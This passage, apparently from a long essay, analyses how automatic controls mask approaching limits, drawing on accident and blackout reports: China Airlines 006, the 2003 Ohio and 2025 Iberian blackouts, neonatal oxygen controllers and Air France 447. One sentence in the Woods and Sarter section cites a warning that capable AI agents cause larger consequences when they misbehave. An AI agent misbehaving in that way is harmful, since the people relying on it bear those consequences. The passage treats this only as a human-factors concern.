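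Norman then imagines two flights with the same slowly developing fault. On one, the captain hands control to the autopilot, and on the other, to the first officer, who flies by hand. From the captain's point of view, both flights are now automated. The autopilot will compensate for the fault, and the crew will notice it only by chance. The first officer, however, will probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew will start looking for the reason.

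The comparison assumes that the first officer notices the growing correction and mentions it. A first officer holding the wheel would probably notice, because it takes more and more effort, but might not mention it, as another of Norman's cases shows. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly from a fatal heart attack, and the first officer had not realised. The captain was also president of the airline, had recently hired the first officer, often flew low and hardly ever answered callouts. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

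Norman uses the Cape Cod crash to argue that automation is not the underlying problem, since a crew can lose track of what is happening without it. The crash supports that conclusion, but it also weakens the thought experiment, which compares an ordinary autopilot with an unusually good colleague. Norman expected the first officer to do better than the autopilot but was still planning a formal experiment to test this.

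Norman's explanation, that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it, is more convincing. An engineer who has to build a device that holds the wings level is finished when it does so, and testing that function will not reveal that the crew cannot tell how the device is doing it. The controller in the model also works perfectly for 20 minutes without a display of u.

### What happened on China Airlines flight 006

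One of Norman's cases is the China Airlines upset of 1985, which advocates of an override also cite. In Norman's account, the aircraft slowly lost power from its outer right engine, and the autopilot compensated until it could no longer do so. The crew then had too little time to work out the cause before the aircraft rolled and dived.

The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) confirms the mechanism. The right outer engine was producing almost no thrust, so the aircraft tended to yaw and roll to the right. The autopilot could use the ailerons and spoilers, which roll an aircraft, but not the rudder, which normally corrects uneven thrust. It held the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel to the left, up to a limit of 22.9 degrees.

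| Local time | Bank angle | Wheel, to the left | Share of the autopilot's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 2° left | 7° | 31% |
| 10:13:10 | 3° left | 20° | 87% |
| 10:13:43 | 3° left | 22.9° | 100% |
| 10:13:58 | level | about 22.9° | 100% |
| 10:14:33 | 23° right | 22° | 96% |
| 10:14:50 | 64° right | 20° | 87% |

In the first three rows, much as in the model, the bank angle barely changed while the autopilot used up the rest of its authority. The real case was worse in one respect, because the correction added to the disturbance. Rolling left without rudder makes an aircraft slip sideways, which increases drag. The extra drag helped to slow the aircraft, and as it slowed it needed more wheel to stay level.

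The autopilot reached the limit of its control authority while the aircraft still had much more available. After the captain disconnected it, the recorder showed wheel angles of nearly 60 degrees in both directions. According to Boeing's training manual, with an outer engine out and the other three at maximum continuous thrust, rudder trim can supply all the rudder the aircraft needs, leaving the pilot to turn the wheel only slightly to hold the wings level. The captain used no rudder before losing control.

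The NTSB report differs from Norman's account, in which the crew were unaware of the developing problem. The flight engineer saw that the engine was not responding and told the captain that it had failed, and the crew tried to restart it. They did not know how far the wheel had turned. The NTSB also disagreed that time was short, finding that the crew had "more than enough time" to prevent the upset, which came more than three minutes after the engine lost thrust. On two earlier flights of the same aircraft, the same engine had lost thrust at a similar height, and the crews had descended and restarted it safely.

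The investigators named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. But they wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". With the captain's hands off the controls, only the turning wheel and the airspeed would have shown in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse, and pilots do not normally check the wheel when they scan their instruments.

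Masking explains the period up to about 10:13:58. For the next 52 seconds the attitude indicator, one of the main instruments, showed the aircraft banking further and further to the right. The captain did not notice because he was preoccupied with the falling speed. When he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the bank was 64 degrees, and he soon became disoriented in cloud. Better feedback about the wheel might have prevented this by alerting him a minute or two earlier, but the last part of the sequence was an ordinary failure to look at an instrument that was reading correctly.

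### The objection that the information was there

Flight 006 illustrates the main objection to Norman's view. As in the fuel leak, the autopilot moved the same control wheels the pilots used, in full view of the crew. If the crew did not look, the fault seems to lie with their monitoring, and the remedy would be better training and discipline.

Norman concedes that the crews did not lack information "in the technical sense", but no person or system commented on it to draw their attention. While writing the paper, he took part in what he calls an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak, in a NASA simulator of a Boeing 727. The second officer again failed to notice the turned wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident, because the normal work of the cockpit had drawn attention elsewhere. This was only one crew, but it is hard to blame the lapse on ignorance of the danger.

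A weakness of the reply is that no evidence could refute the theory if every cue a crew misses counts as poor feedback. It would be fairer to call a cue good feedback if a competent crew, busy with its normal duties, would usually notice it in time. By that standard, the control wheel is poor feedback because it is outside the normal scan and moves slowly, but the attitude indicator on flight 006 is good feedback that the captain missed.

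The FAA has since moved towards Norman's position. Its February 2001 policy statement, *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, explains that the agency had traditionally treated autopilots as conveniences that did not relieve the crew of any responsibility, and had expected pilots to notice when one was not flying safely. The agency changed its view after several accidents and incidents. In one, in 1991, an airliner cruising at 31,000 feet rolled into a steep bank and lost nearly 10,000 feet. Investigators found that a failed autopilot can roll an aircraft so slowly that the crew barely perceives it.

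The policy also describes a case that fits the model well, in which ice builds up on an aircraft flying slowly on autopilot and gradually reduces the effect of the controls. The pilot could feel the controls changing when flying by hand, but not while supervising the autopilot. Eventually the autopilot runs out of authority and disconnects, leaving the pilot with an aircraft that is out of trim, close to the stall and flying badly. The FAA concluded that regulators could not assume crews would reliably detect such problems from the aircraft's own cues.

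### Woods and Sarter on silent automation

Norman's autopilots did one steady job until they reached the limits of their authority. By the 1990s, aircraft had many automatic modes, some of which could change without a direct command from the pilot. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) combines evidence from simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. Pilots described the automation as "strong but sometimes silent", meaning that it could change what the aircraft did and give little indication that it had.

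Woods and Sarter use the term automation surprise for a situation in which the crew's picture of what the automation is doing has drifted away from what it is actually doing. Surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
- The operator has gaps in understanding how it behaves in different situations.
- The feedback about its present and future actions is weak.

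Crews usually discovered the discrepancy from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays. They noticed, for example, that the aircraft had flown through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then, a crew may have little time to recover.

This extends Norman's argument to the automation's future actions. Showing the captain of flight 006 the correction his autopilot was making would have helped him, but a pilot whose autopilot is about to change mode also needs to know what it will do next. Woods and Sarter's favourite example of good feedback is the moving map, which shows the planned route ahead at a glance. They thought a similar display for climbs and descents would be much harder to design.

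Woods and Sarter also refine Norman's reply about information that was technically there by distinguishing data availability from observability. Data are available if they exist somewhere in the cockpit. Observability concerns how much mental work it takes to extract their meaning, and Woods and Sarter would test a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for. The wheel on flight 006 made the data available with very low observability. Woods and Sarter warn that investigators tend to confuse the two because, after an accident, investigators know which reading mattered and can easily say that the crew had everything they needed.

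Their paper is a synthesis and gives no figures for how often surprises occur or how many accidents better feedback would have prevented. Woods and Sarter also return to the question of authority, arguing that operators should be able to direct the automation as well as observe it. An operator who can see what the automation is doing may still be unable to change it except by switching it off and taking over completely, often when the situation is already getting worse. On flight 006, the captain could adjust the autopilot's pitch or disconnect it, but could not make it use the rudder.

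In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) describe the related danger of literal-minded systems, which act correctly according to a model of the world that does not match the world they are in. Woods (2025) applies the same warning to AI agents, arguing that the more capable they are, the larger the consequences will be when they misbehave.

### Why a single alarm threshold is not enough

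The obvious remedy is an alarm, but in the model its threshold is difficult to choose. If the alarm sounds when the displayed quantity y reaches 1, it comes almost two minutes after saturation, when the operator has already lost control. If the threshold is 0.05, the alarm sounds soon after the start and stays on, so the operator can't use it to tell minute 5 from minute 15.

An alarm on the correction u works better. Set at 8, or 80 per cent of the maximum, it gives four minutes' warning. If the disturbance grew ten times as fast, it would give less than half a minute. A brief gust might also push the correction past 8 for a few seconds and trigger a false alarm. The designer can filter out gusts by requiring the correction to stay above 8 for a full minute, but the alarm would then sound about half a minute too late for the fast disturbance.

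On flight 006, an alarm set at 80 per cent of the autopilot's wheel limit would have sounded before 10:13:10, at least half a minute before saturation and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. A one-minute filter would have delayed it until about the moment of saturation or later. Even without the filter, the alarm would have sounded while the crew were dealing with a failed engine, and the captain might not have taken it in.

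False alarms make operators less likely to respond. If an autopilot runs short of authority on one flight in 100,000, and its alarm sounds needlessly on one flight in 1,000, then an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. Norman complained that each instrument had its own threshold and its own buzzer, and that the number and unreliability of these alarms caused much of the difficulty. Bainbridge had already pointed out that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, and had asked who would notice if the alarm system itself stopped working.

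The FAA faced these objections when it consulted on its policy. It wanted a sound and a visual caution before the autopilot reached a state that would be hard to recover from by hand, early enough for the pilots to take hold of the controls. One possible trigger was the autopilot staying near the limit of its roll authority for a set period, as happened on flight 006. Some commenters replied that several of the proposed triggers occurred in normal flight and would cause frequent nuisance alarms. One argued that existing autopilots were safe and that crews who relied on the new alerts would monitor less.

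The FAA agreed that designers had to choose the thresholds carefully, and limited the early alerts to conditions that persist or build up over time. A sudden fault that requires immediate disconnection needs no earlier warning. The FAA rejected the argument about reliance, saying that the alerts were an added safeguard for a vigilant crew and that pilots sometimes miss even obvious cues. It offered no measurements of how the alerts would affect monitoring, so the commenter's concern remained unresolved.

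The policy also covers limiters. If an autopilot has envelope protection, the system should alert the pilots when the protection acts and either the condition lasts or the crew needs to do something. The policy was not binding, and the FAA intended to move its contents into its guidance on autopilot approval, whose current version is *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014).

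Woods and Sarter wanted feedback that grows in stages as the automation approaches its limit, instead of a single alarm. It should show that the automation is having trouble or taking extreme action, not merely that it is active. A tone for every autopilot trim adjustment, for example, would sound so often that the pilot would learn very little from it. They admit that defining "extreme" for every situation is hard, and they warn against adding a separate alarm for each newly discovered problem.

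Norman faced the same difficulty. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for increasing wheel deflection or a leaking tank, but in 1989 nobody knew how to build one that would recognise an unforeseen problem and mention it as tactfully as a colleague would. Crews found the attempts of the time as irritating as "a nagging, 'back-seat driver'". Researchers have since tested more continuous forms of feedback, including forces in the control stick.

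### What a limiter keeps the operator from learning

In all these cases the automation hid the machine's present state. A limiter that clips commands, passing on those below the limit and cutting larger ones down to it, also hides how the machine behaves beyond the limit. If the operator commands c and the limiter is set at L, the machine receives the smaller of the two, and its response is

response = f(min(c, L))

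where f describes how the machine behaves. The operator can learn f from experience up to L but no further. Every command above L produces the same response, so pushing harder teaches nothing new.

An operator who has reached the crane limiter's 8-tonne cut-out a thousand times knows that the crane can hold 8 tonnes, at least in the conditions of those lifts. The experience would have been the same whether the structure failed at 8.2 tonnes or at 14. The operator also doesn't learn whether the crane would give some warning before it failed, such as a creak or a lean.

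Bainbridge and Norman both give reasons to think missing feedback matters. Bainbridge held that operators develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on the results, and that people understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they practise it. Norman argued that people build their mental model of a machine entirely from what they can observe of the machine, its surroundings and their instructions. A limiter prevents operators from observing one region of the machine's behaviour.

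This complicates Lauber's case for hard limits, which rested on airline pilots' inexperience near those limits. A limiter protects pilots from the consequences of that inexperience, but it also prevents them from gaining the experience in normal flying.

The loss may be small in practice. Airline pilots rarely go near the stall in any aircraft, and crane operators should not learn the failure load by trial. Simulators can safely supply some of the missing experience, but they can only reproduce behaviour that engineers already understand. The loss is greater when a machine gives natural warnings before its physical limit, such as buffeting before a stall, and the limiter acts before those warnings begin.

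Better feedback about the automation does not fill this gap. A gauge of remaining authority could have warned the captain of flight 006, because he already knew what an aircraft does with an engine out and needed only to see how little correction was left. But even with a perfect display of the load and the limiter's setting, the crane operator may not know how much buffer lies beyond 8 tonnes. The operator has to learn that from the manufacturer, or by practising on a simulator that reproduces what happens past the limit.

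## Hidden reserves in power grids and medical devices

The simple model of camouflage is not specific to flying. Electricity grids have equipment that holds the voltage near its target as demand grows. Some hospital devices adjust a premature baby's oxygen supply to keep the baby's blood oxygen within a set range. In both cases, the operator's main reading is the quantity the equipment holds steady.

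### How capacitors can hide an approaching voltage collapse

Motors, transformers and heavily loaded power lines need reactive power as well as the real power that does useful work. Reactive power flows back and forth between the source and the equipment's magnetic fields and delivers no net energy. A shortage makes the local voltage fall, and a surplus makes it rise. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that conventional power stations can adjust their reactive output smoothly, whereas capacitors, which supply reactive power, and reactors, which absorb it, work in steps.

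In a simple model, a power station supplies a town through a single line and holds its end of the line at voltage E. The line has negligible resistance and a reactance X, which measures how strongly it opposes alternating current. The town draws real power P at voltage V and needs no reactive power. A capacitor in the town has susceptance B, which measures its size, and supplies reactive power BV². The product BX is a pure number that compares the capacitor with the line.

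If δ is the angle by which the town's voltage lags behind the station's, the line delivers real power EV sin δ / X and reactive power (EV cos δ − V²)/X. Because the town needs no reactive power, the line's contribution and the capacitor's must add up to zero. Eliminating δ gives

P²X² = E²V² − (1 − BX)²V⁴

For any load below a maximum, two voltages satisfy this equation, and grids run at the higher one. At the maximum the two voltages meet. Beyond it there is no solution, and the voltage collapses. The maximum load and the voltage at that point are

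P_max = E² / (2X(1 − BX))

V_collapse = E / (√2(1 − BX))

Without the capacitor, collapse occurs at a voltage of 0.71E, so the operators first see the voltage sag a long way. A capacitor with BX = 0.25 raises the maximum load by a third, but collapse then occurs at 0.94E, which looks almost normal.

Suppose the operators add capacitors as the town grows, so that the voltage stays at E. If E²/X is 1,200 megawatts, the margin changes as follows.

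| Load | BX needed to hold V at E | Maximum load with that capacitor | Load margin | Voltage at collapse | Voltage drop per extra megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 MW | 0.05 | 632 MW | 257 MW | 0.74E | 0.03% |
| 523 MW | 0.10 | 667 MW | 144 MW | 0.79E | 0.06% |
| 720 MW | 0.20 | 750 MW | 30 MW | 0.88E | 0.18% |
| 794 MW | 0.25 | 800 MW | 6 MW | 0.94E | 0.44% |

The voltmeter reads E in every row, while the margin falls from 257 to 6 megawatts. More capacitors would help, but if the operators keep the voltage at E, the margin reaches zero at 849 megawatts. A generator in the town could hold the voltage beyond that by continuously adjusting its output, until it reached its own limit.

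Chevalier and Hines (2018), in *Mitigating the Risk of Voltage Collapse using Statistical Measures from PMU Data*, analyse a similar circuit and warn that voltage controls can "hide" an approaching limit. Capacitors can do this, and so can tap changers, which alter a transformer's voltage ratio. *Identifying Useful Statistical Indicators of Proximity to Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2014) describes a simulated network in which the loss of a capacitor lowers the voltage and significantly reduces the stability margin. A tap changer then restores the voltage to near normal.

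The worked example assumes that the town draws the same power whatever the voltage. Many real loads draw less as the voltage falls, which can delay the collapse. In a three-bus example from *Local Measurement Based Robust Voltage Stability Index & Identification of Voltage Collapse Onset* (2022), the power reaching one load peaked at a demand factor of 7.09, but the network did not collapse until the factor reached 8.98. The collapse voltage therefore also depends on what customers have switched on, which a voltmeter does not show.

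### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, concluded that "voltage magnitude alone is a poor indicator of voltage stability". It found that FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, had not monitored its reactive reserves as industry rules required.

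At FirstEnergy's Star substation, the voltage was 98.5 per cent of its nominal value at 11:00. It fell to 97.3 per cent after the Eastlake 5 generator shut down at 13:31, and to 95.9 per cent after a major line failed at 15:05. The company's operators called this typical for a warm summer day. Their alarms were set at 92 per cent and their minimum was 90, although most neighbouring companies used a minimum of 95.

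Just before the line failed, generators in the area had about 688 megavars of reactive power in reserve (a megavar is the reactive counterpart of a megawatt). A 5 per cent fall in voltage would have used up most of this reserve by cutting the supply from capacitors and lines by 330 megavars and increasing the lines' own consumption by 250. By 16:00 the reserve was gone. Neighbouring areas still had plenty, but reactive power does not travel far.

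The investigators simulated the loss of the Perry nuclear plant, the area's most critical generator. If Perry had shut down before 15:05, voltages at key substations would have been close to 93 per cent, too high to trigger the alarms. Yet the area could have taken only another 150 megawatts, about 2 per cent of its existing load. If Perry had shut down after the line failed, the critical voltage at one substation would have been 92.5 per cent. An alarm set at 92 per cent would have sounded only after the grid had passed the point of collapse.

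The operators did have some warning. From 13:13, one of them telephoned power stations to ask for more reactive power, and told most of them that voltages were sagging "all over". Several replied that they were at or near their limits. When the operator of Eastlake 5 tried to increase its reactive output, the unit exceeded its capability and its protection system disconnected it. The area lost all of the unit's output, including nearly 600 megawatts of real power. FirstEnergy's staff therefore knew that individual generators had little reactive power to spare, but they had not worked out how much reserve the whole area needed or at what voltage it would collapse.

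The most important causes of the blackout were the breakdown of FirstEnergy's alarm software shortly after 14:14 and the loss of lines that touched overgrown trees. The Task Force did not regard the shortage of reactive power as a cause in itself. Just before the line failed at 15:05, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 simulated failures. The voltage had fallen visibly, so the automatic correction hid only part of the problem. The case is good evidence that experienced operators can misjudge a margin when they rely on voltage, but weaker evidence that this misjudgement caused the blackout.

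### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage rose too high. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout of its kind in Europe. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power instead of consuming it, and the grid then needs equipment to absorb the surplus. In the worked example, the voltage would likewise rise to 1.33E if the town stopped drawing power but left the capacitor with BX = 0.25 connected.

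Half an hour before the blackout, power began to oscillate across the grid. Operators reconnected lines and cut exports to France, which damped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that by 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts, the upper limit in most of Europe. It then rose quickly. Protection systems disconnected generators, which stopped absorbing reactive power. This pushed the voltage up further and disconnected more generators. By 12:33:24 the peninsula's grid had collapsed.

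Spain allowed its grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The buffer was therefore at most 5 kilovolts, and some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the level they were required to withstand.

The Spanish operators, like those in Ohio, had readings within their limits but could not see how much correction was available. According to pv magazine, the panel found that the operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators were supplying. Several large conventional generators met their reactive targets less than 75 per cent of the time. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their real output, so they absorbed less whenever they generated less, regardless of the voltage.

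Spain's case otherwise differs from flight 006. The autopilot corrected so well that it hid a fault, whereas Spain had too little automatic correction and its voltage had been varying noticeably since the morning. At 12:32 Spain had connected only about 58 per cent of its reactor capacity, but staff had to switch in the rest by hand and ran out of time. A gauge showing 42 per cent in reserve would have been accurate but misleading, because the operators could not use that reserve quickly enough.

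The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that reactors and capacitors cannot make up for generators that fail to provide the dynamic control the rules require. After the final report came out, Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) quoted the company as saying that it "did not fail". The ENTSO-E report does not assign liability. It found that generators had also missed their expected reactive output before 28 April, which supports part of Red Eléctrica's argument but suggests that operators needed a way to see the shortfall.

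### Displays that show the reserve

The most direct display subtracts each generator's present reactive output from its maximum and adds up the differences for each area. After the blackout, the Task Force plotted this for groups of generators in and around Ohio. Such a display would have shown Cleveland's reactive reserve running out while its neighbours still had plenty. It would not have shown how much load the area could still take, which also depends on the lines.

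Computer simulation can answer that question. In a P-V study, engineers increase the load in a model of the grid until the equations have no solution, as in the worked example. In a V-Q study, they lower the voltage at one substation and calculate how much reactive power it needs at each step. The results give the critical voltage and the reactive margin. Operators can also simulate the loss of one line or generator after another to see whether the grid would survive.

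These studies need an accurate picture of the present grid. Without one, a margin calculated from a model can be wrong or unavailable just when operators need it. The regional coordinator, MISO, normally updated its picture every five minutes. On the day of the Ohio blackout, human error and a line failure missing from its data left it without a usable picture for most of the period from 12:15 to 15:34.

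Chevalier and Hines take the warning from the voltage itself, using small fluctuations instead of the average. Demand is always varying slightly, and near collapse each variation moves the voltage more. If σ_P² is the variance of the load and σ_V² that of the voltage, then

σ_V² ≈ (dV/dP)² σ_P²

The size of dV/dP, shown in the last column of the table, grows about fourteenfold from the first row to the last, although the average voltage does not change. Chevalier and Hines used the variance to control a device that supplies reactive power. In simulations of a 3-bus and a 39-bus network, this controller preserved the stability margin better than more conventional ones. The method relies on the operator knowing how much the load normally fluctuates, because otherwise an unusually variable load could look like a weakening grid.

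After the Iberian blackout of April 2025, ENTSO-E's panel recommended that grid operators be able to see their reactive margins in real time and that reactors switch automatically. Automatic switching would have helped during the blackout, but it would also make a real-time display of margins more necessary. Staff who connect reactors by hand know how many they have used, whereas with automatic switching the voltage may stay steady even as the last reactor comes into use.

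### Automatic oxygen for premature babies

Premature babies often need extra oxygen because their lungs are immature. Too little or too much oxygen can contribute to lung disease, eye damage and brain injury, according to *The effectiveness of automated adjustment of inspired oxygen in preterm infants*, a systematic review. Nurses monitor blood oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, and adjust the proportion of oxygen in the gas the baby breathes.

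Nurses find it hard to keep a premature baby's oxygen reading within the target range. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* cites a study of babies born before 28 weeks in which they spent only 16 to 64 per cent of the time in range and 20 to 73 per cent above it. *Advances in respiratory support for high risk newborn infants*, a 2015 review, reports that in short trials, automatic controllers that adjust the oxygen continuously kept babies in range better than the usual staff, and even better than a nurse assigned full-time. Staff also made far fewer manual adjustments with the controllers. A later review, *Improving Neonatal Care with Technology*, found that the controllers reduced episodes of excess oxygen but seemed to do little to prevent low oxygen.

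The 2015 review also warns that automatic adjustments "could mask a respiratory deterioration". Suppose a baby's blood oxygen reading is 92 per cent in the morning, when the gas contains 25 per cent oxygen, and still 92 per cent in the evening, when the gas contains 45 per cent. The lungs have become worse at taking up oxygen, but the blood reading does not show it. Ordinary air contains 21 per cent oxygen and the device can supply at most 100 per cent, so the controller has gone from using 5 per cent of its range to 30 per cent. A nurse adjusting the oxygen by hand would have made each increase and might have remarked on it, like the first officer in Norman's thought experiment. Fewer manual adjustments mean less work, but the nurse also loses this sign that the lungs are getting worse.

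Ventilators normally display the proportion of oxygen they are delivering, but a nurse starting an evening shift who sees a blood reading of 92 and oxygen at 45 also needs to know that the oxygen was at 25 that morning. A graph of both figures over the day would show the change. The 2015 review suggests alarms that combine the blood reading with the oxygen the baby needs. Such an alarm could sound when the oxygen supply has risen by a set amount over several hours, even if the blood reading has stayed on target.

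Displaying the oxygen supply has a limitation similar to the one in Spain. If a baby stops breathing, the gas does not reach the lungs, so raising the proportion of oxygen from 45 to 100 per cent has no effect. The controller would still appear to have plenty of usable capacity left.

Automatic control could also make deterioration easier to spot, provided that someone checks the record of oxygen supplied. Nurses often respond late to changes and sometimes let the baby's blood oxygen stay above the target range to protect against sudden drops. Under manual control, the oxygen supplied therefore reflects the nurse's habits as well as the condition of the baby's lungs. A controller that follows the same rule all day gives a more consistent record.

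Simulations of power grids have measured how far a margin can shrink while the voltage stays near normal. For newborn oxygen control, the 2015 review raises only the possibility that automation masks a deterioration. Time spent in the target range cannot show whether this happens, because a controller that completely hid worsening lungs would also keep oxygen in that range all the time. A trial would have to compare how long staff took to recognise a deterioration under automatic and manual control, with and without a display of the oxygen trend.

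## What operators know when a protection drops out

The automatic systems in the grid and the hospital kept working while their reserves shrank, but an aircraft's protection can disappear suddenly, when the flight computers reject their sensor data as unreliable and revert to a simpler control law. The pilot must then judge a margin that the automation has maintained for years, usually while dealing with the fault that removed the protection.

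### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from recorders that searchers recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night in light turbulence. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The pilot flying had 807 hours on the type and the pilot monitoring had 4,479. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the air pressure used to calculate airspeed. The measured speeds dropped, the autopilot disconnected, and the controls reverted to a form of alternate law with no angle-of-attack protection. The pilot flying took over and pulled the nose up.

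| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 ft, starting to roll right | Autopilot alarm; displayed airspeed falling |
| 5 to 8 | Nose rising | Two stall warnings, each under a second long |
| 11 | Climbing | Pilot monitoring says "we've lost the speeds" and mentions alternate law |
| 31 | About 37,000 ft, climbing | Left-hand airspeed correct again, at 223 knots |
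| 46 | About 37,500 ft, angle of attack about 6° | Stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 52 | Angle of attack about 10° | Buffeting probably strong enough to deter a test pilot |
| 97 to 100 | About 35,000 ft, falling at 10,000 ft/min, angle of attack above 40° | Captain returns; stall warning stops |
| 263 | Hits the sea | |

The climb used up the aircraft's speed. Ignoring thrust and drag, an aircraft that climbs by Δh slows from v₁ to v₂, where

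v₂² = v₁² − 2gΔh

At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet the true airspeed is about 461 knots, and a climb of 3,000 feet reduces it to about 380. The indicated airspeed, which also reflects the thinner air, fell from about 275 knots to 185. At a given angle of attack, a wing at 185 knots produces (185/275)², or 45 per cent, of the lift it produces at 275. The angle had to rise steeply to make up for the lost lift.

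The BEA also simulated the first part of the event without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed very little, so the pilot needed to make almost no pitch inputs.

### What the displays and controls conveyed

In alternate law, a red and black strip on the airspeed scale normally marks the speed at which the stall warning will sound. On flight 447 the computers had rejected all three sources of airspeed, so they could not calculate that speed and the strip disappeared. The same fault removed both the protection and the display of the pilots' margin, and the A330 did not show the angle of attack directly.

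The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but they did not display a message about it to the crew. The warning screen listed consequences instead, such as the loss of the autopilot and "PROT LOST". The "PROT LOST" message was imprecise, because the load-factor protection still worked. The screen also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which BEA thought could suggest that the main danger was flying too fast.

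Two other cues were misleading. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, vanished and returned without any action by the crew. For ten seconds its target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and later a climb of 1,400. The stall warning depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, whose readings the computers treat as invalid when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. Deep in the stall, the warning therefore stopped when the nose was high and started again when the pilot lowered it. At least twice, he responded to the renewed warning by pulling back.

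The feel of the stick gave little help either. Like other fly-by-wire Airbus aircraft, the A330 lacks the speed stability that makes a pilot pull harder as the aircraft slows. Regulators accepted this because the protection would prevent a stall. In alternate law the protection is gone, but the stick behaves in pitch much as before, so the aircraft can slow to a stall without the pilot pulling back. In roll, however, the stick now moved the control surfaces directly, which the pilot had rarely experienced, and he had to make constant small corrections.

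The margin is also smaller than it appears on the airspeed scale. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the stall warning sounds at an angle of attack only about 1.5 degrees above normal. This corresponds to about 40 knots, because one degree is equivalent to 25 knots in cruise but only 5 on take-off or approach. An upward gust of speed w raises the angle of attack by roughly w/V radians, where V is the true airspeed. At 461 knots, or 237 metres per second, a gust of about 6 metres per second uses up the 1.5 degrees. A crew can therefore get a brief stall warning in turbulence when the aircraft has plenty of speed, and may learn to distrust the warning.

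### What the investigators could and could not establish

The recordings show that the pilot monitoring noticed the reversion and that neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall warning or the buffeting. It is unclear from them whether the pilot flying knew that the aircraft could now stall. BEA suggests that he may have shared "the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall".

He may also have thought that the aircraft was flying too fast. He said he had the impression of speed, and he reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. Yet he had earlier selected full thrust, which suits a stall and would make an overspeed worse. BEA concluded that he was probably responding to both dangers at different moments. It could not determine why he kept the nose up. He might have been following the flight director, concentrating on the roll, or trying to climb out of the cloud, as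 he had said he wanted to do before the failure. The recorder did not store the airspeed shown on his display, so investigators had to reconstruct part of what he saw.

Some later accounts are more definite than BEA's. Van Baelen and colleagues write that the pilots wrongly judged the aircraft to be flying too fast, which BEA treats as a hypothesis. Ackerman, Seefeldt and colleagues, in *Flight Envelope Information-Augmented Display for Enhanced Pilot Situation Awareness*, attribute the crash to the fact that the automation did not clearly indicate the sensor fault, which BEA treats as one cause among several.

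The French courts have also disagreed about the causes. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted. The Associated Press's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies will appeal. The case concerned what the companies should have done about the probes, warnings and training, so the verdict does not settle what the pilots believed.

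### Crews who survived the same failure

The BEA examined 13 other flights on which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and on 12 the aircraft stayed in alternate law until landing. The stall warning sounded on nine. No crew applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not correctly identify the problem. Even so, every aircraft stayed within its flight envelope. Apart from five deliberate descents after a stall warning, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

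In statements covering 17 similar events, many crews said the stall warning surprised them and seemed inconsistent with the situation. The misunderstanding was therefore common, and most crews survived it because they flew a normal cruise attitude or descended. BEA could study only flights with enough data, so the figures are not a reliable estimate of how often crews cope.

In another case, the crew handled the aircraft roughly but still recovered. When the autopilot disconnected on a TAM A330 in 2003, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The angle of attack reached 10 degrees, and the load factor swung between 1.96 and −0.26 g. But the pilots pushed forward when the stall warning sounded, and altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

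### AirAsia flight 8501

On 28 December 2014 an Airbus A320 crashed into the Java Sea, killing 162 people. DW's *AirAsia final report blames crew, computer fault* (2015) reports that the trouble began with a cracked solder joint in the system that limits rudder movement. The system had already failed 23 times, according to AVweb's *Air Asia Report* (2015).

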